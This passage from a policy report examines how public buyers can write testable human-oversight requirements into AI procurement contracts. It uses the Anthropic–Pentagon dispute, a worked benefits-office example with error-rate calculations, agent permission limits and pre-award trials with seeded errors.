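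Its other argument is that forces need to know a tool they plan around will work when they need it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court had similar concerns in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

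These arguments are strongest against a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation. They are a weaker defence of the designation, because the Department could have protected itself by changing suppliers, without barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

### The case for the supplier's limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A manufacturer knows a good deal about how its product fails, and it is normal for a responsible supplier to refuse to support a use it believes is unsafe.

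The other argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law does not yet address what AI can do. The Congressional Research Service confirms that Congress has not legislated on the Department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Department can rewrite, and it is unclear whether violating it would make a use unlawful under the contract. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use may therefore be agreeing to uses that lawmakers never considered.

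This position has weaknesses too. Nobody elected Anthropic, and it has a commercial interest in its reputation. It also had to ask how the Department was using Claude, which suggests it could not see enough to enforce its own limits.

The judges' doubts about the technology can support either side. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They offered this as a reason for the Department to see a risk in buying from a vendor it did not trust. The same unpredictability and opacity are an equally good reason not to let such a model choose targets by itself, whoever supplies it.

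### Why a usage policy is a poor substitute

Both sides make reasonable points about authority and reliability, but a supplier's usage policy is a poor way to secure human oversight whichever side is right.

A usage policy mostly lists what customers may not do. Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out a fully autonomous weapon, but they would not have given the officer with 60 proposed targets more time, better information or the authority to slow down. Suppliers allow most of the military uses of AI that need good oversight.

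The limits may also be lost when the Department changes suppliers, because the new company may have a different policy or none. A requirement in the solicitation, by contrast, applies to every bidder, and the buyer can carry it over to the next contract.

A supplier has few good ways to enforce its policy. It can complain, sue or withdraw the service, and the Department fears withdrawal most. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must now ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help oversight, because operators would keep using the version they had trained on. But the supplier could not step in on its own if it discovered a dangerous fault, so the buyer would need its own means of detecting and stopping one.

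NSPM-11 addresses this need in general terms by requiring AI systems to be controllable, meaning that it must be possible to monitor how they work and what they produce, and to correct problems. This requirement comes from the buyer and is close to a definition of human oversight, but the Department still has to turn it into something that bidders must demonstrate.

### When the buyer does not want to be bound

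A defence ministry may not want a human judgment requirement because it expects to need AI for uses it can't foresee, or fears that an enemy will accept fewer limits. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the January strategy, for example, created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. Directive 3000.09 and requirements that a programme office writes for itself are not statutes, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

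The objection is strong against promises about use. If the Department promised never to use a model in an autonomous weapon, it would give up an option it might want later. But a contract that requires the supplier to deliver a screen on which trained operators can recognise a misidentified aircraft binds only the supplier, and the commander remains free to decide when to use the system. Even a ministry that wants no limits on its operations has reason to want that screen, since the Patriot shootdowns killed friendly aircrew.

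Testing for such a requirement still takes time, and the January strategy also calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find out whether operators can spot a new version's mistakes. But the Department is willing to set standards when it cares about the result. Carahsoft's summary of the same strategy lists benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary procurement criterion, due within 90 days.

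If a buyer does not want oversight, its own requirement will not help, because it can delete the requirement and the supplier has no reason to object. A supplier's refusal may then be a useful warning, but a lasting limit has to come from someone who can overrule the buyer. After the Anthropic dispute, some members of Congress called for rules on military AI.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements and prohibited uses, according to Breaking Defense (2026). PolicyRisk, which publishes automated summaries of bills, reports that one Senate defence bill, S. 4784, would require rules on testing and human oversight before prototyping, earlier than the first review now takes place. If such a bill became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the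 review, and the Department could not remove it by reissuing the directive.

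## Writing human oversight as a testable requirement

A law or directive can require a buyer to secure human oversight, but it rarely includes wording the buyer can use in the solicitation. "A human must oversee the system" is too vague because a bidder could meet it just by naming a person. The National Research Council gives a similar example from software, "the system must be intuitive to use", and lists vague requirements like this among the main reasons projects fail to capture what users need. With a testable requirement, two people can examine the same product and agree on whether it passes.

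For now, the wording matters especially in Europe. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, only a contract can settle whether a system's human fallback is real.

### Features, processes and performance levels

A buyer can write an oversight requirement in three forms:

| Form | Example | What a pass guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
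| Feature | Every recommendation has an override button | A person can reject an output | Whether anyone will notice a wrong one |
| Process | The supplier delivers an oversight plan and a training course | The plan exists and the course took place | Whether the plan works and what staff learned |
| Performance level | Overseers with a stated caseload catch at least 80 percent of errors | The people tested reached that level on those cases | Results with other staff, other errors or later versions |

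Features are easy to check, and some, such as a stop function, are essential. They are also the requirements that buyers are most likely to copy from the law. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not state the Commission's official position, closely follows Article 14, including its "stop" button.

In an optional annex to the model clauses, the buyer describes the "measures" that will ensure human oversight, while in the annex on accuracy the buyer states the required "levels". A buyer who fills in both as printed will set a figure for the model's accuracy but none for how often people must catch its mistakes. The clauses also require the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. To fill this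 gap, the buyer could make the share of errors that people catch one of those metrics.

In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells called the oversight clause in an earlier version of the model clauses "highly qualified" because it required oversight only "as proportionate to the risks". The 2025 version still requires "appropriate" measures that help overseers "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier and a buyer could disagree at length about what it requires.

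A process requirement is useful when the product does not exist yet, or when nobody knows how to measure the result. It is also easy to satisfy without improving anything, as defence buyers found when they accepted plans instead of performance. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government teams to "define human oversight and control mechanisms", which a team could probably do with a diagram of who reports to whom. The agency recommends involving users in the design but does not require it.

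Only a requirement that sets a performance level covers whether people notice and correct errors, but it is the most expensive kind to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments in which overseers supervise a real system. Checklists are quick, but an organisation can tick every item while its overseers miss most errors. Experiments need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, their results may not apply to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them after an update or a change of staff.

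Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. For serious decisions, such as stopping someone's benefits, a checklist will never show clearly whether people catch mistakes, so the buyer should plan for the experiment from the start. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. The buyer therefore has good reason to set the required figure before anyone sees the results.

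A supplier can fairly object that it does not control the buyer's staff, so the requirement has to state the conditions under which the figure applies. In a presentation on British defence practice published by INCOSE (2016), a systems engineering society, the test is whether "these personnel with this equipment and training" can do their tasks to a specific standard under agreed conditions. In an AI purchase, the buyer provides the people and sets their working conditions, while the supplier provides the system and usually the training. Once the conditions are agreed, the supplier cannot blame an excessive caseload if overseers fail the test under them, and the buyer cannot expect the same result if it later doubles the caseload.

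*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) separates these duties by labelling each requirement as a commitment for the system or for people, and links each requirement to the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose clerks approve suspensions without seeing the claimant's payslips. The system must then show the payslips beside the recommendation, and the clerk must check them before confirming.

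### From principle to clause

Abbasi and colleagues provide the most direct method for turning ethical principles into procurement language. Their taxonomy sorts requirements for how people and AI interact into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the buyer should specify |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | What the system must explain, to whom and at what stage |
| Human oversight and control | Which decisions need confirmation, how to override or suspend the system, where to send doubtful cases and who has which rights |
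| User competence and cognitive load | Training and certification, clear warnings and limits on mental workload when time is short |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs, model versions, who did what and who can see the records |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | Limits on learning during use, notice of changed behaviour and approval of updates |

The last dimension is the easiest to forget because ordinary software does not start treating similar cases differently after an update the agency did not approve.

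For each principle, the buyer writes a requirement for how people interact with the system, then a procurement clause. The clause can be a mandatory requirement that every bidder must meet, an evaluation criterion that gives better bids more marks, or an acceptance condition that the buyer checks before deployment. For the principle that people should stay in control, the requirement might be that a clerk can reject any suspension before it takes effect. The buyer could make the override function mandatory, give more marks to bids whose screens let clerks find the evidence quickly, and have typical clerks work through realistic cases before accepting the system.

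The taxonomy is conceptual and untested, so there is no evidence yet that its five dimensions are the right ones or that buyers who use it get better oversight. A buyer can still use it to look for gaps in a draft.

The main weakness of Abbasi and colleagues' approach is that a buyer can follow every step without setting a pass mark. The mandatory requirements they give as examples are all features, namely override functions, logs and explanation screens. Their acceptance conditions include tests with users but do not state how well the users have to do, so a system cannot fail those tests unless the buyer adds a pass mark.

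### What a full requirement contains

The *Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide* (Simpkiss, 2009) advises US Air Force staff to give each requirement two figures, a threshold (the minimum) and an objective (the target), as MANPRINT did. It also advises them to include a rationale explaining why those values matter, with references to the supporting analysis.

One of the guide's examples is a display that soldiers wear on patrol. They must be able to read it by day and night, and its light must not be visible at night from 10 to 50 metres away. Beyond 50 metres the light hardly matters, because the soldiers' night-vision goggles already give off light that is visible from that far. Soldiers have orders to stop using the system within 10 metres of an enemy. Anyone who wants to change either distance can see from these reasons whether the goggles or the orders would have to change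 first.

The format can also work outside defence. The Federal Railroad Administration has published guidance on turning general HSI advice into contract-style statements that railways can put in requests for proposals.

A requirement for human oversight needs ten items. The examples below are for a hypothetical benefits office buying a tool that makes 1,200 recommendations a day on whether to continue or suspend payments.

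| Item | Example | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Every recommendation to continue or suspend a payment | Buyer |
| Overseers | Caseworkers with at least a year's experience of claims | Buyer |
| Caseload | No more than 60 cases per person per day | Buyer |
| Time per case | Six minutes on average, with no automatic approval when time runs out | Both |
| Information shown | The recommendation, the records behind it, any missing data and how uncertain the system is | Supplier |
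| Authority to stop | Any caseworker can reject a recommendation without a manager's signature, and a team leader can stop the tool | Both |
| Error rates | Overseers catch at least 80 percent of wrong recommendations and overturn no more than 2 percent of correct ones | Both |
| Training | Practice on cases with seeded errors until the overseer reaches both error rates | Both |
| Logs | The recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any change, the time spent and the model version | Supplier |
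| No overseer available | New recommendations wait and existing payments continue | Both |

A good overseer needs more than experience. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that an overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and access to knowledge largely match authority, information and skill. Self-control and intentions are easier to overlook. A tired caseworker may lack self-control, and one whose performance rating falls with every override has a reason not to look for errors. The buyer can address both problems through shift lengths and how it assesses staff.

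Caseload and time per case need separate limits. A team can average six minutes per case while spending 20 minutes on a few difficult cases and one minute on most of the rest, so the log should record the time spent on each case. The buyer should also recalculate staffing whenever it automates more of the work. The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) warns that a higher level of automation may change how many staff a system needs.

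"Authority to stop" covers several functions. The draft European standard from DIN has separate clauses for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. In the benefits office, a caseworker who disregards a recommendation to suspend decides the case alone. Reversing a suspension that has taken effect means restoring the payment and perhaps paying arrears, which may involve a different computer system. A supplier could let caseworkers disregard recommendations but not reverse suspensions, and still say that its product allows overrides.

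The training requirement should state what people can do afterwards rather than how many hours they attend. The Ministry of Defence describes training as giving people the skills to operate a system "to a specified level of effectiveness". Specifying training by its results also makes the AI Act's demand for awareness of automation bias easier to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how difficult it is to enforce awareness in law. A buyer can more easily check whether an overseer rejects a wrong recommendation than whether they are aware of automation bias.

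The supplier can build this kind of practice into the product. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that high-risk systems include a "forced error" mode, which generates seeded errors. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a seeded error in live work could harm someone. A buyer that wants the mode should ask for it in the solicitation.

Logs should record both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, as AESIA advises, because calculating how often overseers changed an output requires both. The European Commission's model clauses require the supplier to keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. Real-time access is optional, so a buyer that wants to monitor its overseers during the contract needs to select it.

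Buyers can easily forget to specify what happens when no overseer is available, such as overnight or during a strike. AESIA recommends a way to shut the system down immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the service. The safe default depends on the decision. For benefits, continuing existing payments for a day or two does little harm. AESIA also gives the example of an insulin pump whose doses a doctor must approve. If no doctor is available, either an unchecked dose or no dose could be dangerous, so the requirement has to name a substitute.

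Finally, the requirement needs a test method. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a documented test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerance. Bidders should be able to read that plan before deciding whether to bid.

### Working out the staff and the error rates

Suppose 4 percent of the benefits tool's 1,200 daily recommendations are wrong. That makes 48 errors and 1,152 correct recommendations.

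If a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing every case takes 120 hours a day. A caseworker can perhaps spend six hours a day on reviews, so the office needs 20 reviewers. If it has only five, each must handle 240 cases a day, which leaves 90 seconds per case. The office should do this calculation before it publishes the solicitation. An override button will not make up for having too few reviewers, so if the office cannot afford 20, it needs a different form of oversight or a different tool.

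Suppose the office does hire 20 reviewers, and they catch 80 percent of the errors, which is better than people managed in most of the experiments on overseers. They correct about 38 wrong recommendations and miss about 10. But if they also overturn 5 percent of the correct recommendations, they create about 58 new errors. The office ends the day with about 67 wrong decisions, compared with 48 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

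For review to reduce the number of errors, reviewers must create fewer than they correct. The break-even point is:

highest acceptable rate of wrong overturns = share of errors caught × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

Here that is 0.80 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 3.3 percent. The example requirement sets the limit at 2 percent to leave a margin.

| | No review | All cases, 5% wrongly overturned | All cases, 2% wrongly overturned | 300 riskiest cases, 5% wrongly overturned |
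|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 48.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 24.0 |
| Errors created | 0 | 57.6 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Total wrong decisions | 48.0 | 67.2 | 32.6 | 37.5 |

In the last column, the tool sends reviewers only the 300 cases in which it is least certain, and these contain 30 of the 48 errors. Five reviewers now have six minutes for each case. They catch 24 of the 30 errors and never see the 18 in the other cases. Even with a 5 percent rate of wrong overturns, they leave fewer errors than 20 reviewers with the same rate who check everything, because errors are more common in the cases they see. This depends on the tool's uncertainty being a good predictor of its errors, which the buyer would have to test. Someone should also audit a sample of the other 900 cases.

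A second person could instead check every overturned recommendation. At the 5 percent rate there would be 96 a day, which would take nearly 10 hours to check and require two more reviewers. If these reviewers rejected half of the wrong overturns and kept all the right ones, the total would fall from 67 to about 38. In practice they would probably reject some of the right ones too.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person also identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, so that people and AI together may do better than either alone. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors but overturn 5 percent of correct outputs are good at error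 detection and would pass a requirement that sets only a catch rate, yet they can make the service worse when errors are rare.

These totals treat every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Stopping a family's rent money by mistake may do far more damage than paying an ineligible claimant for another month. At the 5 percent rate, reviewers create 1.5 errors for each one they correct, so review is still worthwhile if the errors they correct are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as the ones they create. If the corrected errors are three times as harmful, the break-even rate rises from 3.3 to 10 percent. The office should explain its choice of weights in the rationale. It may also want separate catch rates for wrongful suspensions and wrongful payments, since a single average could hide poor results on the more harmful kind.

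An update to the tool can also change the break-even rate. Suppose an update halves the tool's error rate to 2 percent, while reviewers still catch 80 percent of errors and overturn 2 percent of correct recommendations. The office now makes about 28 wrong decisions a day with review and would make 24 without it, so review that used to reduce errors now adds a few. The requirement should therefore oblige the supplier to report the new error rate with each update, so that the office can recalculate the limit and decide whether to review fewer cases.

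### Requirements for AI agents

People already have a growing amount to check, and AI agents add to it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites Google's report that AI now generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The paper argues for matching oversight to the task.

AESIA's guide acknowledges that there are often too many actions for people to intervene in each one, yet for high-risk uses it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even at high volume. A buyer can reconcile these positions by requiring approval only for actions that have consequences.

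Suppose an agent processes 200 benefit applications a day and takes 40 steps on each. Approving all 8,000 steps at 15 seconds each would take 33 hours, and 15 seconds is too short for a proper review. But perhaps only 160 of those steps change anything outside the agent's own workspace, such as making a payment, sending a letter or deleting a record. Reviewing each of these for three minutes would take eight hours, which two people can manage.

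The requirement then has to cover several points that a tool making single recommendations does not raise:

- **Permitted actions.** The buyer lists what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. The supplier must enforce these limits in software, because a written instruction to the model works only if the model follows it.
- **Approval requests.** Each request describes the effect of the action in plain language and shows the evidence for it. The buyer sets a maximum number of requests per person per hour.
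- **Reaction time.** The buyer states how quickly a person must be able to notice a fault and stop the agent, and how much the agent may do in the meantime.
- **Unfinished work.** The supplier explains what happens to a half-completed task when someone stops the agent. Otherwise the agent might have issued a payment without recording it.

An office can calculate the limit on reaction time from how fast the agent works and how many affected applications the office can accept. Suppose the agent completes 25 applications an hour. If someone takes 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, about 12 applications will be affected. If the office can accept no more than five, it must cut the reaction time to 12 minutes, slow the agent down or hold its decisions before they take effect. Where nobody can intervene in real time, a delay before decisions become final may protect people better than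 a stop button.

Performance levels still apply, but to different tasks. Overseers might have to reject a stated share of flawed plans, stop a faulty run within 12 minutes, or find a stated share of the errors in a daily sample. Where an automated check replaces routine human approvals, as in Anthropic's coding agent, the buyer should also set both error rates for that check. Less evidence is available to guide these figures than those for single recommendations, so the buyer should base early figures on its own trials.

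Gaube and colleagues also propose that different people oversee the system at different levels. Some correct individual outputs in real time, others look for patterns across many cases and redesign the system or the work, and compliance staff enforce the rules and the contract. When an agent works too fast for anyone to follow, the people who look for patterns may prevent more harm than those who correct individual outputs. The requirement should give the people who look for patterns the aggregate data they need and the right to have the agent's permissions reduced.

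### Whether fixed numbers invite gaming or exclude good products

People who must meet a numerical target may meet it without doing the job well. The US Navy changed its formula for crewing ships until the requirement matched the posts it had already funded. Similarly, a buyer of AI could plant only obvious errors in the test, or set a threshold that its preferred product already meets. A supplier could tune its warnings to the kinds of error it expects in the test. Overseers who are assessed only on the errors they catch could overturn everything that looks unusual.

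Buyers can also avoid numbers by choosing weaker terms. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the Commission had a demanding set of model clauses for high-risk AI and a lighter set for other systems. Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that public buyers might choose between them strategically. Leaving out numbers therefore does not prevent gaming, and it makes gaming harder to spot.

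Several precautions make a figure harder to game. The buyer should set a separate threshold for each of the two error rates, since Simpkiss advises against compound requirements, but bidders must meet both in the same test. The test should contain several kinds of error, including some that no bidder has seen. Someone outside the team that wants to buy the system should approve the threshold and its rationale.

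The risk of excluding good products is more serious. A second tool might make only 12 errors in 1,200 recommendations. Because errors are rare, overseers would catch only half of them, and they would overturn 1 percent of correct recommendations. This tool would fail the 80 percent threshold, even though the office would make about 18 wrong decisions a day with it, compared with about 33 with the first tool and reviewers who meet the example requirement.

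A buyer can avoid this by setting its main threshold on the number and severity of wrong decisions left after review. It should also keep a lower minimum catch rate, because the tool's accuracy may fall when claimants' circumstances or the rules change, and the office will then depend on its overseers. With the second tool, reviewing every case would add errors, since the tool alone makes only 12. The office would do better to review the most serious decisions and a sample of the rest, and the requirement should allow a bidder to propose that.

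Thresholds should also be realistic. Simpkiss warns against setting standards higher than they need to be, asking for "luxury" features or relying on technology that will not be ready in time. The guide also recommends describing the result and leaving the design open, so that a supplier can meet the requirement in a way the buyer had not thought of. The National Research Council suggests using the measured performance of a comparable existing system as the minimum when in doubt. For the benefits office, this means finding out how many wrong decisions its staff make now, because a requirement to be "at least as good as the current service" cannot be tested without that figure.

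Small suppliers may struggle to pay for an experiment with overseers, but Langer and colleagues point out that vague rules are also hard on small businesses, which often have no compliance department to interpret them. With a published figure, a small supplier at least knows what it has to achieve, and the buyer can remove most of the cost by running the test with its own staff. The buyer can also set a modest threshold and give extra marks for results closer to the objective, such as catching 90 percent of errors and overturning only 1 percent of correct recommendations. The modest threshold keeps promising products in the competition, and the extra marks give their suppliers a reason to improve them before award.

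## Testing bids and deciding who can block an award

A required error rate affects who wins a contract only if the buyer uses it to choose between bids. The Army did something similar with the T800 engine when it told bidders that the design must not need more maintainers or more skilled ones. Many defence solicitations don't mention human factors in either the requirements or the selection criteria. According to *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026), bidders competing on price then have little reason to pay for human factors work and often leave it out.

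### Minimums and marks

A pass-or-fail criterion excludes any bid that misses a minimum, whatever its price, while a scored criterion lets a bidder make up for low marks on oversight with a low price.

Suppose the benefits office from the previous section receives two bids of equal technical quality. Supplier A asks for $2.0 million over five years and Supplier B asks for $2.5 million. B's review screen is much better, so B gets 90 percent of the marks for oversight and A gets 20 percent. A gets all the marks for price because its bid is cheaper, and B gets 80 percent of them.

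| | A, oversight worth 10 | B, oversight worth 10 | A, oversight worth 30 | B, oversight worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| Technical quality | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Oversight | 2 | 9 | 6 | 27 |
| Total out of 100 | 86 | 81 | 70 | 83 |

A, the worse system, wins when oversight is worth 10 marks. B overtakes it once oversight is worth about 16, if the extra marks are taken from price. Even with oversight at 30 marks, A would win by 70 to 67 if it cut its price to $1.0 million. A buyer that considers A's screen unsafe therefore needs a minimum standard for oversight as well as a weight. Before publishing its weights, the buyer should also test them on imaginary bids.

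The price marks in this example leave out the office's largest cost, which is its own staff. At six minutes a case, the office needs 20 reviewers on duty, or about 24 on the payroll if 15 percent are away. At $70,000 a year each, those 24 cost $8.4 million over five years. If B's screen let them review a case equally well in five minutes, the office would need only 20 on the payroll and would save $1.4 million, nearly three times the difference in price. The buyer should compare the total cost of each bid, including reviewers' pay.

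A criterion is also of little use if evaluators can't judge bids against it. Herrero et al. (2023), in *Infusion pump procurement process in Spain*, reviewed 29 public tenders for the pumps that hospitals use to give fluids and drugs. Usability was a relevant criterion, but the teams evaluating the bids reported no expertise in human factors or patient safety. Without such expertise or a test with users, evaluators may give marks for a well-written description of the screen rather than for its usability.

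### What procurement law allows

US federal agencies must evaluate bids solely on the factors stated in the solicitation. In the European Union, Directive 2014/24 requires that award criteria be linked to the subject of the contract and that buyers be able to check bidders' claims about meeting them. Buyers under both systems must treat bidders equally.

In the United States, a losing bidder can challenge an award by protesting to GAO or suing in the Court of Federal Claims. A prompt protest to GAO usually halts the contract until GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. Under EU rules, buyers must generally wait at least 10 days between announcing the winner and signing, so that losing bidders have time to object.

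These rules give buyers plenty of freedom to test oversight. Caseworkers' ability to catch a system's mistakes is clearly related to a contract for that system, while a supplier's general reputation for responsible AI may not be. The buyer should publish the test method, the type of staff, the caseload, the kinds of error, the minimum results and the scoring formula. It can keep the test cases secret as long as it withholds them from every bidder. If it then overlooks a bid's failure to meet a minimum because the bid is cheap, a rival that spent money on meeting that minimum has good grounds for a challenge.

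### Running a trial before award

Vought requires agencies to test bids where practicable and asks them to consider building a test environment on their own networks. GAO lists testing bids among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do, so a busy official could easily treat it as optional.

Hospitals have compared products this way. *Human factors engineering* describes a trial of three infusion pumps. Specialists assessed the pumps against design criteria, and then 14 nurses and three anaesthetists used them in tests covering five clinical areas. The two methods agreed reasonably well, and the results clearly favoured one pump. American Nurse's *Focus on Patient Safety* (2017) describes a hospital system that had narrowed its choice to two pumps. Nurses performed risky tasks with both in a simulation. This revealed three potentially serious safety flaws in one pump, and the hospital system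 bought the other.

Small trials like these are good at finding design faults. To measure how often people catch an AI system's mistakes, the buyer needs a larger trial with seeded errors:

1. The buyer collects old cases and establishes the right answer to each. As in the evaluations that Vought requires under the contract, the cases should resemble live ones and no bidder should see them.
2. Each system processes all the cases without human help, which gives its own error rate.
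3. The buyer plants wrong recommendations in the same cases for every bidder. It has to plant them because each system naturally makes different mistakes. Bidders must supply a test mode for this, and the screen must present a wrong recommendation as persuasively as a right one.
4. The buyer chooses typical caseworkers, not enthusiasts or the bidder's experts. Each bidder gives them the training it has offered in its bid, within the same time limit.
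5. The caseworkers review cases at the normal pace for full shifts. They know that some recommendations may be wrong, but not how many or which.
6. The buyer records how many errors they catch, how many correct recommendations they overturn and how long each case takes.

Caseworkers who saw the same case on two systems might remember the answer. With three bidders, the buyer can avoid this by dividing both the staff and the cases into three groups:

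| | First set of cases | Second set of cases | Third set of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | System A | System B | System C |
| Team 2 | System B | System C | System A |
| Team 3 | System C | System A | System B |

Every system is tested on every case, but nobody sees a case twice. Each system is also tested first once, second once and third once, so practice and tiredness affect all three about equally.

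### How many errors to plant

A good result in a small trial may be luck. To allow for this, the buyer can calculate a lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true catch rate. The Wilson method gives:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95 percent bound.

| Errors caught | Catch rate in the trial | Lower bound |
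|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 77% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% |

If the office requires a catch rate of 80 percent, only the larger trial supports the claim that the system meets it. The office can use the matching upper bound for the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. If they overturn 36 out of 2,400, or 1.5 percent, the upper bound is just under the office's limit of 2 percent.

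The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person are not. A careless reviewer, for example, may miss most of the errors they are shown. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number each reviewer is shown and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. Suppose ρ is 0.2. If 20 reviewers are shown five errors each, the 100 errors count as about 56 independent ones, and the lower bound falls from 84 to 81 percent. If five reviewers are shown 20 each, the errors count as only about 21, and the bound falls to 74 percent. The buyer should therefore use many reviewers. It should also plant many different errors, because if 10 people are shown the same 10 errors, their 100 judgements are not independent either.

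Applying the 80 percent requirement to the lower bound can fail systems whose true catch rate is above 80 percent. With 100 independent errors, reviewers must catch at least 87 to pass. A system with a true catch rate of 85 percent would pass only about one time in three, and one with a rate of 90 percent would pass nearly nine times in ten. The solicitation must therefore state whether the 80 percent applies to the trial result or to the lower bound. Small differences between bidders, such as 92 errors caught with one system and 88 with another, could easily be due to chance, so the buyer should give marks in broad bands.

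If 4 percent of recommendations are wrong, as in the office's normal work, a trial with 100 errors needs 2,500 cases. At 60 cases a day, that takes about 42 working days of reviewers' time per bidder. Raising the error rate to 10 percent reduces this to about 17 days. But reviewers who find errors more often may stay more alert than in normal work, so the buyer should expect a lower catch rate in real use.

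### Paid prototypes and competitive pilots

A trial on old cases can't reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The buyer can learn more by paying two or three finalists the same fee to set up their systems for a few weeks. The systems can make recommendations on live cases while other staff decide those cases in the usual way, so a wrong recommendation harms nobody.

The Defense Department can pay for prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are mostly exempt from the FAR. According to GAO, their flexibility may attract companies that do not usually sell to the government, but they risk reducing accountability and transparency. A buyer that uses such an agreement can still publish its test method and the minimum results it requires.

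The evidence that prototyping leads to more usable systems is limited. Ratanaphruks scored 10 defence software programmes on signs of attention to users and found that those using rapid prototyping tended to score higher. But the score partly reflected how the Department bought the software. It also relied on public sources, which have had less time to report problems with newer programmes. One of the three top scorers was the Army's augmented-reality headset programme, whose first two versions did not meet soldiers' needs. Ratanaphruks acknowledges that the programme would probably have scored lower before a new contractor took over.

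A successful pilot may also fail to lead to full use. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that many agencies struggle to move quickly from pilot to production, partly because contract approval can take up to a year. The buyer should therefore explain at the start how it will choose a winner from the pilot and how the winning system could move into full use.

### Human readiness levels

Before a trial, a buyer can ask what testing with users each supplier has already done. The human readiness level scale, published as the standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021, grades this from 1 to 9. The levels below come from a draft of the standard, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021):

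| Level | What the developer has done |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Studied the users and set requirements based on their needs |
| 4–5 | Tested designs and prototypes on parts of the task |
| 6 | Measured how typical users perform with a working prototype in realistic conditions |
| 7 | Tested the final development version where people will use it |
| 8 | Validated the finished system with typical users before full release |
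| 9 | Monitored how people perform with the system in successful use |

The scale matches the technology readiness levels that NASA began developing in the 1970s, and the draft treats a gap between a product's levels on the two scales as a risk. An AI product that many customers already use might be at technology level 9. If its supplier has tested human use only in simulations, it is at human level 6. The draft rates the risk of that combination as very high.

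A buyer could require human readiness level 6 before admitting a system to its trial. But the rating needs supporting evidence. Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard gives no process for generating the data for a rating. Two suppliers could therefore claim the same level based on very different tests. The scale also sets no minimum catch rate.

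*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) proposes a version of these levels for AI. At each level, the developer would have to pass a technical check, such as for the model's accuracy, and a social check, such as for whether users can interpret its output. The paper illustrates the levels with one example, a model that helps maintenance staff prioritize repairs, but does not test them in a purchase.

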